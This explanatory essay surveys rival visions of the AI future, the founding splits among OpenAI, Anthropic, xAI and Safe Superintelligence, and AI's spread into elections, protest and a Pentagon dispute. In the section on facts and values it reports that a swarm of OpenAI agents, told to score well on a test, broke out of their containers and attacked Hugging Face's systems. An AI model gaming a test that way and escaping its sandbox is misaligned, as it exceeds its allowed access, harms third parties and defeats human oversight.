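# Competing visions of the AI future and the risk of conflict between rival AI projects

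## What people disagree about, and why it could matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do work that otherwise takes human thought. AI systems now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few firms, most of them American or Chinese, build the strongest systems. People disagree about what this technology is for, who should control it and whether anyone should build it at all, and some have the money or state power to act on their views. This disagreement could split AI development into hostile camps that neglect safety to stay ahead, sabotage each other or go to war.

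A vision of the AI future, or "vision", is a view of what advanced AI should be for, who should control it and how fast, if at all, people should build it. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, and a project is an organised effort by a firm, a state or a coalition to build it. Many people have a vision but no project. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The word has recently also been used more loosely, in a way that doesn't indicate how capable a system is. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to rebrand AI in general as "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

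### The main visions

Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, wants the industry to build as fast as it can. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, one of three texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse in *The Stories We Govern By*, he argues that everything good comes from growth and that only technology can provide growth without limit. On this view, delay harms people, such as patients whose treatment comes too late. People who share this view also suspect large firms of citing safety to win rules that shut out smaller competitors, as Justen explains in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists.

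The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and agree on an international "off switch" for it. MIRI argues mainly that nobody knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human life, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not let people correct the mistake. In about 1998, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was urging the fastest possible route to superhuman intelligence, according to Justen. He changed his mind after spending years looking for a design for a benevolent system and finding none that satisfied him. Milder proposals would slow the work without ending it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI firms signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier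 AI capabilities advance.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues for a middle way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that refusing to build AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how the middle way should work. A careful firm near the front develops and publishes safety methods, recruits and customers reward it, and competitors copy the practice so as not to lose people. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He admits that the leading firm has the most influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Justen reports that some in the AI safety community regard Anthropic as the cautious actor that may save the day, while others, especially around Yudkowsky, regard it as a hypocrite.

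Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fears a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, and wants to prevent it by giving powerful AI to everyone. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the related argument that open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify, give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. The objection is that nobody can recall a downloaded model, and Axios noted that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, performs at the level of the most advanced models.

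Others put national strength first, and the US and Chinese governments each have an official version of that aim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the starkest case for it. He thinks that AI will soon do AI research itself, so a lead of months could become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. He concludes that the United States and its allies must get there before China does. But Justen found people invoking the slogan "beat China" to support opposite policies, both denying China advanced chips and selling them to it.

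Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020, is among those who put AI's present harms first. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which holds that the needs of communities should direct technology, rather than markets or what is technically possible. Surveillance, biased decisions and badly paid data work already harm people who have little power to object. DAIR considers the decision not to build a harmful system a legitimate result of research.

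### Speed, control and purpose

Most of these people can't be placed on a single scale from fast to slow, because they also disagree about who should control the pace. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology firms, is close to Amodei on speed and agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want Amodei or the industry to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wished to slow. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants government to hold the tools for pacing and decide whether to use them.

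People can favour the same policy for different reasons. MIRI and DAIR would both leave some AI systems unbuilt, but MIRI wants humanity to survive, while DAIR wants technology to serve the people it now harms. Andreessen and Aschenbrenner both want AI developed quickly. Andreessen wants abundance and trusts markets to spread it, whereas Aschenbrenner wants one group of states to prevail, which may require a good deal of government direction.

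The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that writes on internet policy, observed that many leading players say they have two fears, one of uncontrollable AI and one of China. It considers this position incoherent because the first fear calls for slowing down through global cooperation and the second for speeding up alone. That seems too strong, since a government can withhold chips from a rival and still negotiate with it, as Amodei proposes. But withholding chips is unlikely to make the negotiation easier.

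### The standing of AI systems

In 2026 a dispute about the moral status of AI, which had mostly occupied philosophers, reached the management of two large firms. In January Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, a statement of the values it wants the model to have, which it uses in training. The company says in the document that it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that the question is open enough to justify caution. In February it held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, to ask about its preferences, and then gave the model a blog. Amodei has said he is "open to the idea" that AI could become conscious (Yildirim, 2026, *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society*).

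Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, attacked this approach in September in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026). First, he argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trains it on a text that calls that status uncertain. Second, he says Anthropic teaches Claude to imitate a person with a self and preferences, and people then respond to the imitation. Third, he thinks consciousness very probably requires a living body. His underlying argument is that a system more capable than humanity will be hard to govern, and harder still if it believes humans are infringing its rights.

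The first objection is a good one, but it removes a piece of evidence without showing that Claude feels nothing. On the third, Suleyman grants that the science is not settled, which seems inconsistent with his opening declaration that AIs are not conscious. The control argument differs because it concerns the consequences of training a model to think it may have rights, whether or not the model is conscious. He has not softened that argument, and by December he was calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

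New evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious (Landymore, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, 2026). But he also warns against trying to build conscious machines (Christopher, *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*, 2026), and no measurement of consciousness could show whether he is right about that.

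### Facts and values

The same division appears in the other questions. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) examine the long dispute between researchers who fear uncontrollable AI and researchers who work on present harms. They trace much of it to a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. They also find a difference in values that would remain even if both sides agreed on that likelihood. One side tends to favor the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while the other gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

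Evidence can settle only the factual part of the disagreement. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense, because people could learn little about dangerous models by studying the weak ones of the time. Two developments in 2026 changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, told to score well on a test, had broken out of their containers and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his disagreement with MIRI is largely factual. But even if two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, one may accept it for the sake of curing most diseases, while the other may refuse to impose it on billions of people who never consented.

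How far apart people are on the facts is the subject of Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They collected public statements by experts, from primary sources where possible, and sorted the predictions into three doctrines:

- Dominance: the first to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
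- Extinction: humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or lose its power for good.
- Replacement: AI will take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, but states and economies will go on in recognisable form.

Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone will learn to control superintelligence in time. The paper lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from zero for Yann LeCun, then at Meta, through 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, who includes deliberate misuse, to above 95 per cent for Yudkowsky. These figures are uncertain, and the paper gives Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, 50 per cent in one place and 10 to 20 in another. Amadori and colleagues did not count how many experts hold each doctrine, and they concede that many fit more than one (they cite Amodei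 under all three). They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, organisations that warn of extinction from AI, and they end by calling for urgent international curbs. Their categories are still useful because the doctrines give such different reasons for hostility. Someone who expects replacement can lose a race and only be poorer, while someone who expects dominance sees losing as unacceptable, and someone who expects extinction has little reason to care whose superintelligence it is.

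Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the values in three manifestos, each from a different camp: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022). They examined how each one describes a good future, who wins and who loses, whether AI continues earlier technology or breaks with it, and how much people can still change. The manifestos conflict on who should hold power and whose voice should count, with MIRI looking to global coordination, Andreessen to entrepreneurs and DAIR to marginalised communities. But all three share what Oldenburg and Papyshev call determinism, because each author treats the future as fixed unless the world adopts that author's remedy.

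Three texts are too few to represent three movements, and "disaster unless we act" is a warning rather than strict determinism. The observation is still relevant to conflict, because people who believe that everything depends on one decision that must be made soon will find it hard to compromise on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to learn from observable harms and revise the rules as they go. They acknowledge the usual objection that a catastrophic failure would leave nobody a second chance to learn.

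### From disagreement to conflict

The fear is that people who disagree about the AI future will set up separate projects, that these projects will grow hostile and therefore race, and that the race will lead to sabotage, political violence or war. Enmity measures hostility by how bad one project thinks a rival's success would be, from no worse than its own success to as bad as a disaster. A race is a contest in which each project speeds up because it fears that another will get there first. Amodei's Race to the Top is not a race in this sense, because it is a competition over good conduct.

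Disagreement does not always split people into rival projects. It has produced rival laboratories, including Anthropic, but the employees who signed the pacing petition worked for the firms they wanted the power to slow. Separate projects can also cooperate. In September 2026, six competing AI firms joined Trump in signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is weak evidence of restraint, since Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early December, less than three months after Suleyman's essay, Microsoft and Anthropic had both signed a joint appeal for a rapid move to stronger cryptography, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI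 #197*. They gave up little by cooperating on this, because the danger threatened them all.

Bristow and colleagues warn that hostility becomes more likely when opinions sort into two blocs, so that a person's view on one question predicts their views on the rest. Opinions on speed, control, purpose and the standing of AI do not yet line up that way, and people who disagree on one of these questions often agree on another. Even a hostile project may not race if it is too far behind to gain by hurrying or if it can strike a bargain. Projects can also race without a clash of visions. Karpf sees firms racing for market share and investors' money. In most commercial races, the loser simply sells less. Such a race would end in violence only if someone expected a loss they could not bear and believed that an attack would prevent it.

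## How disagreement over goals splits AI development into rival projects

Several of the leading AI firms exist because their founders did not trust an earlier one. Usually, a group comes to believe that the leading project will misuse advanced AI or build it carelessly. Its members cannot change that project, either because they work elsewhere or because they work there and have lost the argument. They then raise money, hire some of the few people able to do the work, and found their own project. The new project competes with the others for staff and customers, and its founders hold power that someone else may distrust, so the process can repeat.

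Founders usually say they are starting a new laboratory because of their goals for AI. They may also want money, credit or control, all of which a new laboratory can bring them, so their public statements are weak evidence of their motives.

### OpenAI against Google

There is better evidence for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded the company in 2015 and sued it in 2024, and the dispute made the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world.

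Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because he thought its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to a New York Times account quoted in a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best won, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. The two men did differ over goals, but another commenter suspects that Musk would have found some reason to distrust any rival. The emails give this some support, since the founders wrote much more about the danger of Google having AI than about what Google would do with it.

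Recruiting was a struggle from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some stock. The researchers, at least, seem to have cared more about the mission than the money.

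By 2017 OpenAI needed more money for computing power. Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, estimated that the smallest computer cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. The founders agreed that they might need a for-profit company to pay for this, but disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control, which he said would shrink quickly. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, answered that the plan could give him absolute power over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis could create.

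In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main aim, and admitted that the prospect of their own financial return had influenced them. Musk stopped the negotiations and left the board in February 2018, after concluding that OpenAI could not keep up with Google unless it joined Tesla.

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI from a charity into a business without his knowledge. He had put $38 million into it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to return up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jurors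 therefore never considered whether the founders had broken their promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

Judging by the record, neither OpenAI nor Musk was simply defending the original goal. OpenAI drifted from it, dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). But Musk had told the founders that they needed "billions per year immediately", according to emails that OpenAI published and Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's lawsuit a tactic to slow a competitor, which he denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

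### The projects that came out of OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. He and former colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, with $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had worried about AI for years. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he left because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. His account closely fits a split over goals, but he gave it years later while running a competitor, and outsiders have no trove of private emails to check it against. Money does not explain the departure well, because the founders gave up senior posts at a well-funded laboratory for a firm with no product. It probably mattered more later, when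 Anthropic took billions from Amazon and Google and needed sales to justify the investment.

The split may have made all AI developers move faster. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the schism between the two firms led to a race-like dynamic, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might otherwise have come later. This is hard to prove because Google and Meta were also competing.

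In November 2023, a dispute inside OpenAI nearly led to a merger instead of another split. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Many outsiders thought the dispute was over whether to put caution or commercial goals first. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said he had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. If so, the loss of trust was partly about safety.

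Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board then discussed merging with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company, but that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within a week. Many of the employees believed in him, and many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

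Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The firm said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not rush it. His departure is the clearest split over goals in the series. The firm still raised about $3 billion in its first year, from investors who presumably expected a return. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, resigned the same week and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic, which strengthened an existing rival.

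Musk's motives for founding xAI look more mixed. He registered the company in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He said he wanted an AI that sought the truth and had not been trained to be politically correct. That is a difference of vision, but after the 2017 argument, a wish to control a leading laboratory explains his decision at least as well.

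### The dismissals of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, that this was a "breach of trust", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term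 interests.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Whichever is right, the dismissals could encourage a further split. The three wrote that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement, and staff who think it is dangerous to argue inside a firm have more reason to take their objections elsewhere. However, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors, so dissenters may still prefer fixing an existing project to starting a rival one.

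### States that want their own models

Governments can go through similar steps. AI Singapore, a national programme, built a family of language models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asia. Its developers wrote that existing models were biased in their cultural values and political beliefs, because so much of their training text came from Western, English-speaking societies. In December 2023 Singapore announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for this kind of work. The programme still relied on foreign models. It had built some versions on American models, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

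South Korea was stricter. In 2025 its government chose five teams to compete to build a national model, and in January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver's team for using a component of Qwen. The government seems to have been motivated more by industry and security than by values. Neither country's models are near the frontier, and a model that serves local languages well does not threaten anyone.

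China matters more for the risk of conflict because its firms are close to the frontier of AI development. Since August 2023 it has required generative AI services for its public to uphold "core socialist values", so American firms could not offer their models there unchanged. China would presumably want its own AI industry anyway, for economic and military reasons, but the rule means neither side can expect to find the other's systems acceptable. OpenAI's founders anticipated this rivalry. In July 2017, after reading about Beijing's plans for AI, Musk wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed and sketched a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit company to "government project", with no date for the last stage.

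### What holds projects together

The cost of computing discourages such splits. Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. He suggested attaching it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the work. OpenAI turned to Microsoft instead. Cost has since pushed other projects into mergers. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and xAI has merged with SpaceX. But a new project can still start if it finds a backer, and Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence found theirs quickly.

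Investors have helped both to prevent splits and to sustain rival projects. In 2023, Microsoft helped keep OpenAI together by offering jobs to its employees, which made their threat to leave credible. But Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with stakes in two rivals has a reason to keep both in business and little need to make them merge.

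Researchers who move between firms bring methods and friendships with them, which should make cooperation easier, but this has not always been enough. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal to test each other's models for dangers and got as far as contracts before it collapsed (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). Competition law may discourage closer ties, since four consumers have already sued leading firms for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

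In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI employees about three possible ways to govern superintelligence, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They were a full merger of the main laboratories, which he called the "Demis" plan after Demis Hassabis, an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and a single firm so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He preferred the inspectorate and rejected rule by one firm. He also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate.

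### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety.

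There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the promise. The merger talks of 2023 came closest in effect, but they arose from the board's quarrel with Altman, and nothing suggests that the directors invoked the charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of OpenAI's aims published in April 2026, leaves the promise out. Altman writes only that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Altman does not expressly withdraw the old commitment or explain its omission, though he promises in the same text to be open about how and why OpenAI's principles change.

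The promise had a weakness from the beginning, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious and shared its values. People who founded a project because they distrusted a rival are unlikely to decide that the rival qualifies. By 2026 Anthropic, which describes itself as the careful firm, was winning, according to Karpf, but OpenAI gave no sign of preparing to assist it.

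### One project or several

The best case against relying on a single project to avoid the dangers of rivalry begins with the possibility that the project falls into the wrong hands or makes a mistake that nobody outside can see. Brockman made part of this argument to Musk in March 2016, when he wrote that many AI agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. Altman argues in his principles that it is much better for people to hold power over superintelligence in a decentralised way than for a handful of companies to control it. Wide access does not require several developers, since one firm could sell to everybody, but that firm could also cut anybody off.

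Having several projects brings other advantages. Rivals have a motive to find fault with each other's methods, as Suleyman did with Anthropic's. They can try different approaches to safety, so that one wrong idea does not undermine every project. They also give dissenters somewhere to go. When Leike lost confidence in OpenAI, he could continue his work at Anthropic. If the world had only one frontier laboratory, a researcher who fell out with it would have to give in or leave the field.

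How much protection having several projects offers depends on whether the sound ones can contain a failed one. Suppose that three equally strong projects each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerous AI, independently of the others. If one dangerous AI is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project. If two sound projects can contain one dangerous AI, a catastrophe takes at least two failures, and the risk falls to about 3 per cent.

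The numbers are only an illustration, and both assumptions are doubtful. The firms use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. The 10 per cent would also rise if having more competitors made firms less careful, as some models of AI races predict. In January 2016 Sutskever accepted that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe system first if AI could improve itself very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build. Several careful projects would offer little protection in that case, because containment takes time. Brockman's argument works best when the rivals are about equally strong, but such rivals also have the most reason to hurry.

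## How the dispute spreads into politics, protest and violence

Most people with strong views on AI will never found a rival project, but they can vote, give money, protest or attack the people who build it. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains, expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions. He predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) that brain-like machines would create the main political issue of the 21st century. A later paper, *The Artilect War*, describes how he thinks the war would come about.

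### De Garis's argument

An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is de Garis's word for a machine with godlike intelligence. He calls people who want to build artilects Cosmists and people who want to prevent it Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists. The argument has six steps:

1. Artilects will become possible this century. De Garis estimates that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, while a hand-held machine that stored one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many.
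2. The public will see them coming, because robots and other products will get smarter every year. Whether to build artilects will then dominate world politics.
3. People will divide about evenly. When de Garis asked his audiences to vote, between 40 and 60 per cent usually favoured building artilects.
4. Neither camp will give way. Terrans will accept the deaths of a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. Cosmists will regard building artilects as a kind of religion, and they will have the support of a vast industry and of armies that dare not fall behind a rival state.
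5. Terrans will have to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose. Cosmists will foresee this and arm themselves.
6. The war will kill billions. De Garis extends a curve that runs from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead) through the First World War (20 million) to the Second (50 to 100 million).

The fifth step is the best part of the argument. It describes a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival before it becomes stronger, and the reasoning can hold even if neither side is malicious. But it assumes that Terrans are nearly certain that artilects would kill them and that no law or treaty could stop the builders. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten has good reason to want a ban, but much less reason to start a war that would itself kill billions.

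The other steps in de Garis's argument vary in quality. Processing speed is not the same as intelligence. He expected storage on single atoms by 2020, which did not happen, though AI has advanced quickly without it. People who attend a talk on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity, and a vote against building a machine is not evidence of willingness to kill. De Garis noticed that most people, himself included, had mixed feelings, yet he concluded that an even split would make the conflict more bitter. Mixed feelings seem more likely to lead to compromise. The curve of war deaths is based on three points and omits the eight decades since 1945, in which no war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

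The camps might also separate instead of fighting. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) discusses a magazine interview in which de Garis imagined the Cosmists escaping a Terran-dominated Earth.

De Garis also predicted that, before the war, political parties would form around the question, the debate would turn nasty, and people would then assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. He expected the war itself late in the century, but people can already check the earlier stages against events.

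### From disagreement to camps

Bristow and colleagues took their warning about opinions sorting into two blocs from political scientists and conflict scholars, who call this ideological sorting. Sorting makes people easier to stereotype and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people on one side who can vouch for something the other side believes. Their conceptual essay contains no measurements of its own, so it cannot show how far opinion on AI has sorted or how much sorting adds to the risk of violence.

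More than 30,000 people signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause. Some researchers who work on AI's present harms objected that it favoured speculative dangers over harms that firms were already causing. The technical dispute became personal. Some critics went on to trace the other camp's ideas to eugenics, and some in that camp dismissed the critics' concerns as "pet issues".

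Bristow and colleagues think the factual disagreement over uncontrollable AI also affects whether people believe their opponents are sincere. A company's warnings seem like advertising to people who think the danger is imaginary, while those who mock the warnings seem reckless with everyone's life to people who think it is real. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes a dispute in which one side expects deaths from delay and the other expects them from carelessness. Each side can therefore blame the other for deaths that have not happened yet, which makes the distrust worse.

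American voters' opinions on these questions do not yet divide neatly by party. The clearest evidence concerns data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI. In the summer of 2026, 61 per cent of adults opposed new ones in their area, up from 49 per cent in a survey that ended in March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Majorities of both parties were opposed, at 69 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, as were 53 per cent of independents. The 15-point gap between the parties is still large enough for one of them to exploit. Opinions of AI in general barely changed over those months.

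In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8 per cent of the opponents knew of a data centre near their home, so many are probably objecting to something larger than noise or water use. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, both attack AI as a threat to working people. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions in American AI politics, including separate populist factions on the left and in Trump's movement, whereas De Garis expected two main ones.

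### Money in the 2026 elections

Donors are more clearly divided than voters. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its biggest donors, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

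Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a linked nonprofit but barred it from spending the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Estimates of the total depend on what people count. Stan cites a tracker's count of $79 million spent across 68 congressional seats. Gage gives $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher figure, over $180 million, because it counts donations, including those to groups that conceal their donors.

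According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First supported him, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending then went to contested races in the general election. The largest sum was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

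Other industries spend in the same way, and the Campaign Legal Center compares the effort to earlier ones by cryptocurrency and oil firms. It is less common for people behind two competing developers to fund opposite sides of an argument about whether their product is dangerous. Still, each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so both have a reason to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

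The election could make that harder. Democrats did well, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. But *AISN #85*, an AI safety newsletter, describes AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran.

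### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then clashed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

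Amodei refused to back down. In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused his company, Anthropic, of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars its products from Defense Department work. Vox reported in March that OpenAI then agreed to let the Pentagon use ChatGPT for classified work, apparently in place of Claude.

The government had used two legal grounds, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal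 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

The government can reasonably argue that elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. But it could have acted on that principle by ending the contract. Labelling the company a security risk also threatened its business with defence contractors and showed other developers that they might lose business if they refused. The appeals court's reasoning could apply beyond this contract. Any developer can build its values into a model, so a government could suspect any project whose vision differs from its own.

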